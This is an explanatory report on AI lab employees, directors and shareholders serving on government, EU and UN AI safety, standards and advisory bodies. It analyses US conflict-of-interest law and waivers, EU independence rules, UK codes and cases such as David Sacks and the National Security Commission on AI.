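# AI Lab Executives and Staff on Standards and Safety Bodies

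## What these dual roles are and why governments use them

Governments, the United Nations and standards organisations have set up bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Some people have a dual role because they hold a seat or post on one of these bodies while also working for, governing or owning part of an AI company it affects. These companies are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, for example, is a senior technical adviser at the US government's AI testing centre and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Other fields have had such arrangements for much longer. Bankers sit on the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks, and doctors with drug-company ties sit on the committees that advise on new drugs.

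### Three kinds of body

Members of a standards committee agree on a technical document, for instance on how to test a model for some danger, and companies decide for themselves whether to follow it. Companies can lose some of that freedom when a law refers to the standard, because the committee has then in effect drafted part of the law. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, reviewed recent US bills on the outside checking of AI systems and found that many relied on existing standards because lawmakers had no criteria of their own to include.

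*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest three institutes, which the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation. Staff give a model tasks to learn whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how far it can act on its own, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. Institutes of this kind can report their findings and write guidelines, but they cannot stop a release. The American one was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its duties under a still newer name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*: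 to be industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and help industry develop voluntary standards.

The minister, agency head or UN official who receives an advisory board's advice may ignore it. The board's power comes from choosing which issues to raise and from the awkwardness of overruling a panel of well-known experts. Some advisory committees, such as the American ones on drugs, vote in public on a set question. Others publish a single agreed report, which gives outsiders very little evidence of what each member wanted.

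### Five kinds of tie

A current employee of a lab draws a salary, often holds shares or options, and answers to a manager. A director helps govern the company and owes it a duty of loyalty, but may own none of it. Christiano, for example, wrote that he holds no OpenAI equity when answering questions under his *personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. A shareholder may have no job at the company and no say in how it is run, but gains when its value rises. A person on loan works at the public body for a fixed term while the company keeps their old job open and, in some schemes, continues to pay them. One person can have several of these ties at once, and a lab's chief executive often does. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ: a shareholder can sell their shares, while an employee can end the tie only by resigning.

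This report includes former employees only as a comparison. They may keep friends at the company and hope to return (those who keep shares count as shareholders), but they no longer serve two organisations. Christiano was in this position when he first joined the US institute. NIST noted at the time that he had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team. US ethics rules treat the tie to a former employer as one that fades, and bar most dealings with that employer for one year. The tie doesn't fade for somebody who still holds both posts. If former employees judge a lab's products just as current employees do, training and outlook probably explain their judgments, and removing the salary would change little.

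### Conflict of interest, and what bodies do about it

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines a conflict of interest in its guidelines for public officials as a clash between public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how the official does the job (OECD, 2003). For example, an official who helps write export rules for chips while owning shares in a chip maker has a conflict of interest. Private interests include family, outside affiliations and talks about a future job, as well as money. Under this definition, the conflict exists before anybody has done anything wrong. If the interest has improperly influenced a decision, the OECD prefers to call it misconduct or abuse of office.

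The definition describes an actual conflict. An apparent conflict exists when outsiders would mistakenly think that a private interest could sway the official. If a model tester sold all her lab shares before taking the post but an old filing still lists them, she has an apparent conflict but no actual one. Many rules cover appearances too, because the public seldom knows all the facts. The US Office of Government Ethics (2025), in *Personal and business relationships*, tells federal employees to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality. It adds that an employee's reputation for honesty is irrelevant. This is a sensible rule because almost everyone appointed to such a body has a good reputation.

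Three tools for managing conflicts of interest are common. A declaration of interests lists a member's jobs, holdings and other ties. For example, a new board member might enter her stock options in a lab on a form. Declarations may be public or confidential; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the labs, calls for public registers. Recusal means standing aside, as when a member with Anthropic shares leaves the room while the committee discusses Anthropic's model. A waiver is official permission to take part despite a declared interest. The Office of Government Ethics gives a similar example, which it calls an authorisation, in which a tax official's child takes a job at a company whose long audit is nearly done. The agency may let the official finish the audit because nobody else knows the file.

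Recusal works well for a decision about one named company but poorly for a general standard, because every lab has an interest in nearly every clause. A member from a lab who stepped aside for each conflict would have almost nothing left to work on.

Regulatory capture occurs when public oversight is steered towards the interests of the industry it covers. A regulator would be captured if it made the largest lab's internal procedure the compulsory safety test because that lab had supplied the draft and pressed for it, and smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The economist George Stigler set out the idea in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A conflict of interest belongs to a person, and capture to a body or its rules, so each can occur without the other. Lobbyists can capture an agency whose staff have no financial stake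 in the industry, and a committee full of lab employees can write a strict standard. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture, because the group may have been right.

### The case for the seats

The labs know most of what an overseer needs to know. A serious evaluation requires data, logs and access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, observe that the companies hold these and so largely control what gets tested, who tests it and what the public hears. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, stresses that firms' knowledge of how to tune their systems in use and weigh one goal against another is tacit and hard to hand over to the state. A current employee can convey this knowledge in a meeting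 better than a document could, and what they know is up to date.

The need for access to models is a weaker argument for giving lab staff seats on these bodies. The British and American institutes negotiated early access to new models, and CAISI has since extended its arrangements to three more companies, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such agreements don't require anyone from a lab to hold a seat. Access therefore supports the case for a seat only if the person holding it would share information that the agreement doesn't cover. That is quite possible, but it is a narrower claim than defenders of these seats usually make.

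Money is another reason governments use these dual roles. Dickinson cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that the federal government is severely short of staff with AI expertise and pays too little to recruit and keep them. Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's resources in 2024 at about a dozen staff and $10 million. An adviser who serves part-time, or whose company keeps paying them, costs a government little. The OECD guidelines acknowledge that strict rules may deter some people from public office altogether, though how many is unknown. The OECD's overview *conflict of interest* says that movement in and out of the public sector transfers skills, but that only nine member countries collect data on how often it happens.

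Defenders also say that rules have to be workable. A standard can require a measurement that nobody knows how to take, and the engineers responsible for taking it are likely to notice first. Officials do value such help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who prized public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But anyone may submit a public comment without having a seat on a standards or safety body.

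Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract every source cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This is some evidence against the view that industry is the main supplier of facts, but the study covers businesses of every sort, of which frontier labs are a small part, and it counts only citations. A lab's most valuable knowledge may be an unpublished test result, which nobody can cite and which its lawyers would keep out of a public comment. A defender of the dual roles could argue that this is why lab staff should have seats on standards and safety bodies, but that argument holds only if they speak more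 freely there.

### The case against

The most obvious worry is bias, which does not require bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues draw on forensic science, where experience has shown that expertise and good intentions do not prevent it. A preference can affect what an expert notices and which evidence they follow up. Companies may introduce bias more deliberately. Dickinson argues that dominant firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices and present them as best practice, leaving competitors with other designs or smaller budgets to struggle. He is arguing against technology-specific regulation in general, and regulatory capture is one of his main examples, so he has little reason to discuss cases where the industry's draft was also the best available. The mechanism is still plausible, and it works through the same tacit knowledge that makes lab employees attractive as members.

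A seat also gives access to privileged information. A member may see a draft test before her company's model has to pass it, or a rival's results before the rival has released anything. Under the OECD guidelines, officials should not use inside information for private gain, but a member who follows this rule still cannot forget what she has read. A lab that expects a competitor's employee to read its file also has a reason to hand over less. That would reduce the body's access to information, which the seat was meant to improve.

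The effects on status are harder to establish. An official appointment makes a company look responsible, whatever its conduct, and a researcher who accepts a company's post may lose some freedom to criticise it. Readers of Christiano's statement disagreed about this. One said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to act with less integrity. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice for influence inside powerful institutions while others stay independent. Neither had evidence beyond personal experience.

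Seats are also scarce, so each one a lab fills is closed to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff and the contractors labs hire. They also cite other researchers' warning that evaluators and lab employees, who often share social and professional networks and similar views on AI risk, could form an ideological "monoculture". If academics and civil society groups are left out, standards and safety bodies may lose evidence as well as fairness, given what Tran and colleagues found in the comment files.

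Removing everyone with company ties would not make a body independent, however, because it could still be too close to politicians. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), carried a report that the White House had recently asked officials of the US institute to report informally to one of its offices.

### What "weaker" oversight could mean

Both sides say that these seats make oversight better or worse, often without saying what they would measure. There are at least five candidates.

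| Measure | What one could count | Difficulty with AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | How often members with ties side with the company, compared with members without ties | Bodies that work by consensus may record no votes |
| Strictness of text | Binding requirements and numerical limits in the first draft and in the final one | Drafts may be confidential, and a softer limit may have a sound technical reason |
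| Enforcement | Inspections, fines, blocked releases | Safety institutes without regulatory powers, and advisory boards, can do none of this |
| Accuracy of tests | How often a reassuring result comes before real harm, and how often an alarm proves false | The worst harms are rare, and many results stay secret |
| Public trust | Confidence in the body before and after an appointment | Most polls ask about AI oversight in general |

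Accuracy matters most and is the hardest to observe. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the American institute had stopped publishing its research. Without publications, outsiders cannot check its record. Strictness of text seems easier to observe, but an official who acknowledges a company's input has not necessarily acted on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

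Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed progress. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, 56 percent would entrust the rules to independent experts. These results show broad support for independence in general, but not whether the public would consider a lab employee independent if she disclosed her shares and recused herself when she had a conflict of interest.

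The measures can also conflict. A member who votes for his own company's position may be biased, or he may be the only person present who understands the test. A strict text that nobody can verify may do less for safety than a modest one that is enforced. If members with ties vote differently, the tie, or something that goes with it, makes a difference. Showing that the difference is for the worse requires a further measure, above all accuracy.

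No study has randomly assigned lab staff to some AI bodies and not others, then compared the results. The bodies are few and young, much of their work is confidential, and governments choose these members for their expertise, which makes it hard to separate the effect of that expertise from the effect of their ties to labs. Researchers therefore rely on several kinds of evidence. Case records of AI bodies show who sat on them and what the bodies then did, but provide no comparison group. Membership counts and interviews show who takes part and what they think of one another, but not what the body would have written without them. Formal models and laboratory experiments can isolate how a stake affects advice, but the researcher invents the stakes. The long statistical series come from drug regulation and central banking, where scholars can match disclosed ties to recorded decisions. But the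 members there are doctors and bankers, and a drug committee usually votes on one company's product, while an AI standard applies to every lab.

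## What the conflict-of-interest rules allow and forbid

A US official who works on a government matter that affects her own finances may be committing a crime under section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she acted wilfully. Congress passed the section in 1962, and it covers the whole executive branch, including part-time advisers, as well as the directors of the Federal Reserve Banks. The EU and Britain rely mainly on deciding who gets and keeps a seat.

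### Section 208, step by step

The first element is whose financial interests count. Under the section, these are the official's own and those of her spouse, her minor children, any general partner, any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and any employer with which she is discussing a job. A lab employee who advises the government is therefore treated as having all of the lab's financial interests, even if she owns none of its shares.

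She must also have taken part "personally and substantially" while knowing of the interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser cannot defend herself by saying that someone else made the decision.

The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that an interest disqualifies an employee only if there is a close causal link between the matter and any effect on that interest. Under the office's regulations, the size of the gain or loss doesn't matter, but the link can't depend on a chain of speculative events. If an official recommends that labs pass a government test before each release, the cost to the labs follows directly. If she recommends more money for university AI courses, which might one day give labs more graduates to hire, the link is probably too loose.

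The last element, the "particular matter", causes the most trouble for AI. The ethics office defines it as a matter focused on the interests of specific persons or of a "discrete and identifiable class" of persons. This produces three levels:

- A matter involving specific parties concerns named companies. One example is a decision on whether to buy Anthropic's model for a government department.
- A particular matter of general applicability concerns a whole class but no named party. A reporting rule for the few companies that train the largest models would qualify.
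- A broad policy affects a large and varied group, and section 208 does not apply to it at all. A national plan to teach schoolchildren about AI would be one.

In the office's examples, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, but a change in how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax is not. Frontier labs are a far smaller class than truck operators, so most rules written for them should also count as particular matters, though rules for everyone who uses AI might not.

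### Exemptions and waivers

The ethics office has exempted some interests for all officials, in part 2640 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An official may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund. She may also own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies that are parties to a matter. For a matter of general applicability, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. The exemption for individual shares does not cover private companies, so even one unlisted share in a lab can disqualify her.

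Anyone above the limits needs one of the two kinds of individual waiver in section 208(b). Under paragraph (b)(1), the official describes the matter and fully discloses her interest. Before she acts, the person responsible for her appointment must determine in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. The regulations direct that person to consider the value of the holding, its share of her total wealth, how much discretion she will have, and how sensitive the matter is.

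Paragraph (b)(3) applies only to special government employees on advisory committees. It requires the appointing official to certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is easier to meet because it allows even a large interest if the need outweighs it. Few people understand the newest AI systems, so an agency can nearly always argue that it needs the member.

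### Advisers, committee members and representatives

A special government employee may work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 209 forbids regular employees to take outside pay for their government work, but exempts special government employees and anyone who serves without pay. A private company may therefore pay such a person for time spent on government work, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) noted in a release about the White House adviser David Sacks. The rules are more flexible because the job is temporary, so Warren and her colleagues objected to any service beyond 130 days.

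Under part 2640, special government employees on advisory committees may also work on a matter of general applicability that affects their outside employer, provided it affects the employer only as one of a class. The exemption does not cover shares in that employer. A lab engineer with a salary and no equity could help such a committee draft advice on testing rules for all labs without a waiver, but a colleague with $30,000 of stock would need one. This is odd, since the engineer's livelihood may depend more on the lab than her colleague's savings do.

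Section 208 does not apply to representative members, whom an agency appoints to speak openly for a company, an industry or some other group. They are not government employees, so they file no government financial disclosures and need no waivers. The theory is that open partisanship is harmless if other interests are also represented. In practice, the category depends on the letter of appointment. The Government Accountability Office warned in 2004 that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted the members' own expert judgment, which let those members avoid the conflict rules.

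The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to most groups that include outsiders and that federal agencies or the President set up to obtain collective advice. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", so in principle a committee with members from AI labs should also include people with other views. The agency must guard against improper influence by special interests. It must also file a charter, announce meetings in advance, generally open them to the public and make the committee's papers available. It can close a meeting for reasons such as classified information or trade secrets, and these exceptions would cover a good deal of work on frontier models.

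Courts disagree about how far they can enforce the balance duty. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused to judge the composition of trade committees because it found no usable standard in the law. In 2020 a judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing was unlawfully unbalanced because its members all came from law enforcement. A committee of only lab executives would closely resemble that commission, but one with six executives and two professors would be harder to challenge.

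### The Sacks waivers

Sacks, a billionaire venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a general partner of his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Section 208 therefore treated the firm's interests as his own. A White House adviser who does not sit on an advisory committee can use only the (b)(1) waiver, so the White House had to decide that what he still owned was not substantial enough to matter.

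Fortune (2025) reported, citing a government ethics memo, that Sacks and Craft had first sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Such sales strengthen the case for a waiver by reducing the official's interest, both in absolute terms and as a share of the official's wealth. Measuring the interest as a share of wealth favours the very rich. A $10 million stake is 1 percent of a billionaire's fortune and might look insubstantial, while a $2 million stake could be most of what a researcher owns.

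The White House limited the waiver of 5 March 2025 to "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. By its terms, the waiver let Sacks help write rules for every crypto company, but not work on an enforcement case against a single exchange in which Craft had invested.

The White House also gave him a waiver for AI. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, as The Public's Radio reported in *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The number of investments is a poor measure of the size of the conflict, because one large stake can be worth more than hundreds of small ones.

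Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress provided for waivers and a person who acts under a valid one commits no offence. Her complaint about their breadth is stronger. The procedure in (b)(1) suits a known matter and a known interest, but the person signing a waiver for a whole industry has to judge hundreds of holdings against decisions that nobody has yet proposed.

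Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had cost him a lot of money because he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts. The sales are relevant, since someone hoping to profit from office would be unlikely to start by making them. His claim about conflicts is harder to accept, because someone without a disqualifying interest does not need a waiver. The ethics office also does not make the final decision. An executive order gives the Counsel to the President the power to grant waivers to White House staff, after consulting the office where practicable. The Lever pointed out that Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver.

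By June 2026 Sacks was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Because the council is an advisory committee, the easier (b)(3) test can be used for its members.

### The EU's two AI bodies

The EU has put its independent experts and its stakeholders in separate bodies. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a much larger Advisory Forum of stakeholders, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

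The panel has some influence over the labs. A simple majority of its members can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk, which adds to the company's duties. If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

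The members must therefore be independent of every company that provides AI. The AI Act sets this condition in *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the details. Under Article 10 of the regulation, an expert may not be an employee of a provider or in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence", at any time during the two-year term. The regulation contains no waiver. The Commission can dismiss a member who stops meeting the conditions, and it considers possible conflicts when it assigns individual tasks.

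The ban applies only to current ties. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. Most of the members work in academia.

Article 10 leaves some cases unclear. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A university that offers the public its own chatbot seems to fit this definition, and its professors are employees. The Commission could accept them under the phrase about affecting independence, but it could also accept someone with closer ties to a company than the public would expect.

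Article 10 does not mention shares. If its ban on jobs and contracts fully defines independence, a shareholder who is neither an employee nor a contractor qualifies. The ban can also be read as a minimum, with "independent" keeping its ordinary meaning, so that a large holding also disqualifies an expert. The second reading seems better, because the AI Act requires independence without restricting it to employment. Either way, the expert must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise her, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The declarations are published online with her CV.

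The Advisory Forum has no such independence requirement, and it includes companies by design. Article 67 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*, requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small firms and larger ones. The forum advises on request. The Commission must also consult it when asking standards bodies for new standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), so a company with a seat can comment early on documents that will later shape its legal duties.

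The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. In November 2026, the chief operating officer of one member, the Portuguese predictive analytics company Starkdata, became one of two co-chairs, representing commercial views, as the Commission reported in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The other co-chair comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights group. Article 67 does not bar frontier labs from the forum, and readers can check whether any belong in the Commission's register of expert groups, which lists the members. The forum is not fully separate from the panel either, since TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish research organisation, announced that it had one employee on each body.

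In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and asked whether the forum would become another lobbying avenue for AI businesses. ECNL campaigns for civil society groups and has a seat on the forum. The other four-fifths may include universities and public bodies as well as companies, because universities and public bodies often have a different legal status from non-profits. The count suggests that groups defending the public's rights will need academic allies to outvote business.

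### British appointments

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Ministers and departments apply codes, and a member who breaks them can expect to lose the post rather than face prosecution, although the common-law offence of misconduct in public office covers serious abuses.

Three codes matter most for AI. The Governance Code on Public Appointments requires interview panels for regulated posts to explore candidates' possible conflicts of interest. The Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies requires members to declare private interests and to stand aside from matters in which they have a financial stake. The Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils has similar rules for expert advisers, with a public register of interests.

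Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, so they are bound by the Civil Service Management Code. They must tell their department about any shareholding they could further through their official position, and must sell it if told to. None of these codes sets a value below which a holding is harmless or above which it disqualifies the holder. The department decides case by case, which lets it take unusual careers into account but makes its decisions hard for outsiders to predict or criticise.

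The Governance Code covers only the posts that the government has listed for regulation. A minister who wants an adviser for a few months can usually appoint one without an open competition. The department should still manage the adviser's conflicts of interest, but the Commissioner for Public Appointments does not regulate the appointment.

### One researcher, eight seats

Suppose an Anthropic researcher owns 24,000 vested shares worth about $2 million, and eight bodies each offer her a seat before the company goes public.

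| Seat | Can she keep her job at the lab? | What happens to the shares? | What can the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time tester at a US agency | No, in practice | She sells, stands aside or obtains a (b)(1) waiver | The waiver, on request |
| Part-time White House adviser | Yes, but she needs a waiver for matters affecting the lab | As above | The waiver, on request |
| Special government employee on a US advisory committee | Yes, for matters affecting labs as a class | She sells, stands aside or obtains a (b)(3) waiver | The waiver, on request, and most committee papers |
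| Representative on the same committee | Yes | She keeps them | Most committee papers, and whom she represents |
| EU Scientific Panel | No | She declares them; the Commission judges her independence | Her declaration |
| EU Advisory Forum | Yes | She keeps them | The membership list and annual report |
| Tester at the UK AI Security Institute | No, unless she comes on loan | She declares them and sells if told to | Usually nothing |
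| UK scientific advisory committee | Yes | She declares them and stands aside where they matter | The register of interests |

US and EU conflict-of-interest rules have nearly opposite priorities. A US advisory committee can accept her job at the lab, but her shares are a problem. The EU panel does not allow the job but has no explicit rule on shares. If she resigned from Anthropic and kept the stock, her position would improve much more under the EU rules than under the US rules, where it would hardly change. The American concern about equity makes economic sense for a person with $2 million at stake. The European rule deals better with loyalty to colleagues and instructions from a manager, which do not depend on owning shares.

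The third and fourth rows describe the same woman on the same committee. As a special government employee, she must give her independent judgment, and her shares are a legal problem. If she is appointed as a representative instead, she speaks for Anthropic and can keep all her shares. An agency that wants her knowledge but also wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason to appoint her as a representative, although the public then loses an adviser who is obliged to give it her own opinion.

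Recusal would work best for the full-time testers. A former Anthropic employee at either institute could leave Anthropic's models to colleagues and test those of other companies. But if she still held Anthropic stock, section 208 could disqualify her from that work too, since a bad result for a close rival may raise the value of her shares. Whether the link is close enough to disqualify her would depend on the test and what the government planned to do with the result.

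### After the stock-market listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price was $83 and the first trade was at $111.50, so the value of her holding rose from $1.99 million to $2.68 million without any action by her. By the close on 20 November, the price had fallen to $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), and her holding was worth $2.12 million.

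Because the stock is listed, she can use the American exemptions for small holdings. At $88.30 a share, she could keep 283 shares and work on rules that apply to all labs, provided her holdings in other affected companies were also small. She could keep 169 shares and work on a matter in which Anthropic was a party. Reaching either figure would mean selling about 99 percent of her stock. If she kept 283 shares, a four-cent rise in the price would put her over the limit.

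Selling is easier in a public market, but she may have to wait. MarketWatch reported that company insiders still had billions of shares locked up after the offering. If hers were among them, she would have to recuse herself or obtain a waiver until the restriction ended. A regular federal employee who has to sell can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if she reinvests in Treasury securities or diversified funds. Special government employees cannot get one, so a part-time adviser who sells must pay the full tax, even though the job may last only a few months.

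The listing also makes it easier to trade on inside information. Before it, a researcher who learned of a damaging test result had few chances to sell her shares. Now she can sell on any working day, and if the result would lower the price by 5 percent, selling first would save her about $106,000. Securities law forbids this, but the body still has to control who sees results before publication, which was less of a concern while the company was private.

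A listing does not change the legal position in Brussels, because Article 10 does not distinguish between listed and unlisted shares. British departments can more reasonably order a sale once there is a market for the shares. The effect on most other officials is small. Many will come to own a little of Anthropic through index funds, but the American exemption for diversified funds generally covers such holdings.

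### What the rules miss

Unpaid roles are only partly covered. Section 208 applies to a director whether or not the organisation pays her. Paul Christiano has no OpenAI equity, but as a director of the OpenAI Foundation he would still need to stand aside from particular matters affecting its finances, or obtain a waiver. This does not apply to an unpaid mentor or informal adviser to a lab, because she is neither an officer nor an employee. Yet she may value early access to models, or the prospect of writing papers with the lab's staff, as much as a modest fee. The EU rule might cover her if she has signed a confidentiality agreement, which is a contract, but the Commission would have to decide that the agreement could affect her independence.

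A donor's interests are even more remote. A foundation whose endowment is mostly lab shares might fund a policy institute, and a researcher from that institute might join a US advisory committee. Section 208 attributes her employer's finances to her, but not the foundation's. A strict rule for labs might lower the share price, shrink the endowment and eventually end the institute's grant. This effect is probably too speculative to disqualify her, though she may think about it whenever the grant is up for renewal. In the EU, she would have to declare the funding if it could reasonably seem to compromise her independence.

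American law is most permissive when companies share an interest in a policy, as they often do. It allows a lab employee on a committee to advise on rules for labs as a class, and it does not restrict work on broad policy. Sacks helped to shape the executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws. The Public's Radio reported that OpenAI and Google had lobbied for such a measure for months and that states had passed more than 100 laws on AI. Since those laws affect many kinds of business, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the order was a particular matter. Such an order may be worth more to a lab than any single government contract, though the strictest rules would apply to the contract.

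Outsiders often cannot see the American filings, because special government employees on advisory committees usually declare their interests on a confidential form. An agency must release a (b)(1) or (b)(3) waiver on request, but it may remove information protected by freedom-of-information law, and section 208 does not require it to announce that the waiver exists. The EU panel's secretariat must publish the experts' declarations without waiting for a request. It must also identify potential conflicts, but the regulation does not specify how thoroughly it should check the declarations.

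## Lab executives on government and UN advisory boards

Since 2018, governments and the UN have given people from AI companies seats on five prominent advisory boards. Executives on such boards gain influence only through the board's advice and what officials do with it. Documents sometimes reveal that influence. For example, they could show that a board softened a draft after an executive objected, or recommended something that helped her company and that no other member had reason to want.

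| Board | Task | Company people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI (2018) | Advise Congress and the President on AI and national security | Executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among 15 commissioners | Final report March 2021; closed October 2021 |
| French generative AI committee (2023) | Advise the prime minister on national AI policy | People from Mistral, Meta and Google DeepMind among 15 members | Report March 2024 |
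| US Homeland Security AI board (2024) | Advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure | 13 company chiefs among 22 members | Framework November 2024; closed January 2025 |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (members named March 2026) | Advise the President on science and technology | 12 executives among the first 13 members | Continuing |
| UN scientific panel on AI (members appointed February 2026) | Assess AI research for all governments | Four of 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company | Preliminary report July 2026; full report due 2027 |

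Most of these boards drew attention because somebody objected to a member. Executives don't make the news for correcting a technical mistake in a draft, or for getting a clause removed without outsiders noticing. The record therefore tends to leave out both the most useful members and the most skilful lobbyists, and it can't show how common either is.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States should advance AI for defence and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Ben Winters was counsel at EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the commission. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), he objected that companies like these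 regularly competed for defence contracts and stood to profit from the recommendations.

EPIC sued because the commission at first refused to open its meetings and records, and a court ordered it to open both. The commission still withheld all of Schmidt's financial disclosure form, so the government knew what he owned but the public could not compare his holdings with his advice. The form ran to 38 pages, when such forms are usually a dozen at most, according to EPIC (2021). Its length proves little, since a very rich man has many investments and most may have nothing to do with AI.

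Winters compiled a list of Schmidt's interests from other sources. It included Abacus.AI, a fifth of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, and Rebellion Defense, a start-up that built AI to sell to the military. It also included SandboxAQ, which Alphabet spun off in March 2022, after the commission had closed. Rebellion Defense is the clearest conflict, because Schmidt was an early and substantial investor and the commission was helping to enlarge the market for the company's products by urging the Pentagon to buy more AI.

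Another of Schmidt's investments gives less reason to think he shaped his advice out of self-interest. In 2019, while Schmidt was publicly warning about China's use of AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. Quartz reported that the money went through a feeder fund to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. Schmidt did not immediately reply to Quartz, which also published a denial from the fund manager. Critics saw the investment as hypocritical. But if Schmidt had shaped his advice to protect it, he would have argued for a softer line on China, and the commission argued for a harder one.

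According to Fortune (2023), the commission's final report called for a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on AI. That was more than six times what Winters estimated the federal government had spent on AI research and development in 2021. In a press release quoted in Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, Senator Michael Bennet said his 2021 amendments to a large competition bill drew on the commission's recommendations. The commission claimed on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of them already law.

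The advice had an effect, and much of it favoured companies that sell AI and computing power, but the executives may not have been the reason. Congress had asked how to advance the technology, and almost any group of members would have asked for money, which would have helped university researchers too. The commission also called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would reduce American toolmakers' sales. No toolmaker had a seat, so members may have been more willing to impose costs on absent companies, or the security case may simply have been strong.

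The commission's omissions are more suspicious than its recommendations. EPIC had urged it to recommend express, binding limits on the use of AI. Winters complained that the final report mentioned privacy and accountability but made no specific recommendations to protect individuals. AI companies had an obvious reason to prefer that, but so did the commissioners with careers in defence and intelligence, who would not want to restrict their old agencies. Congress could have separated the two influences only by giving the same task to a second commission with no executives on it.

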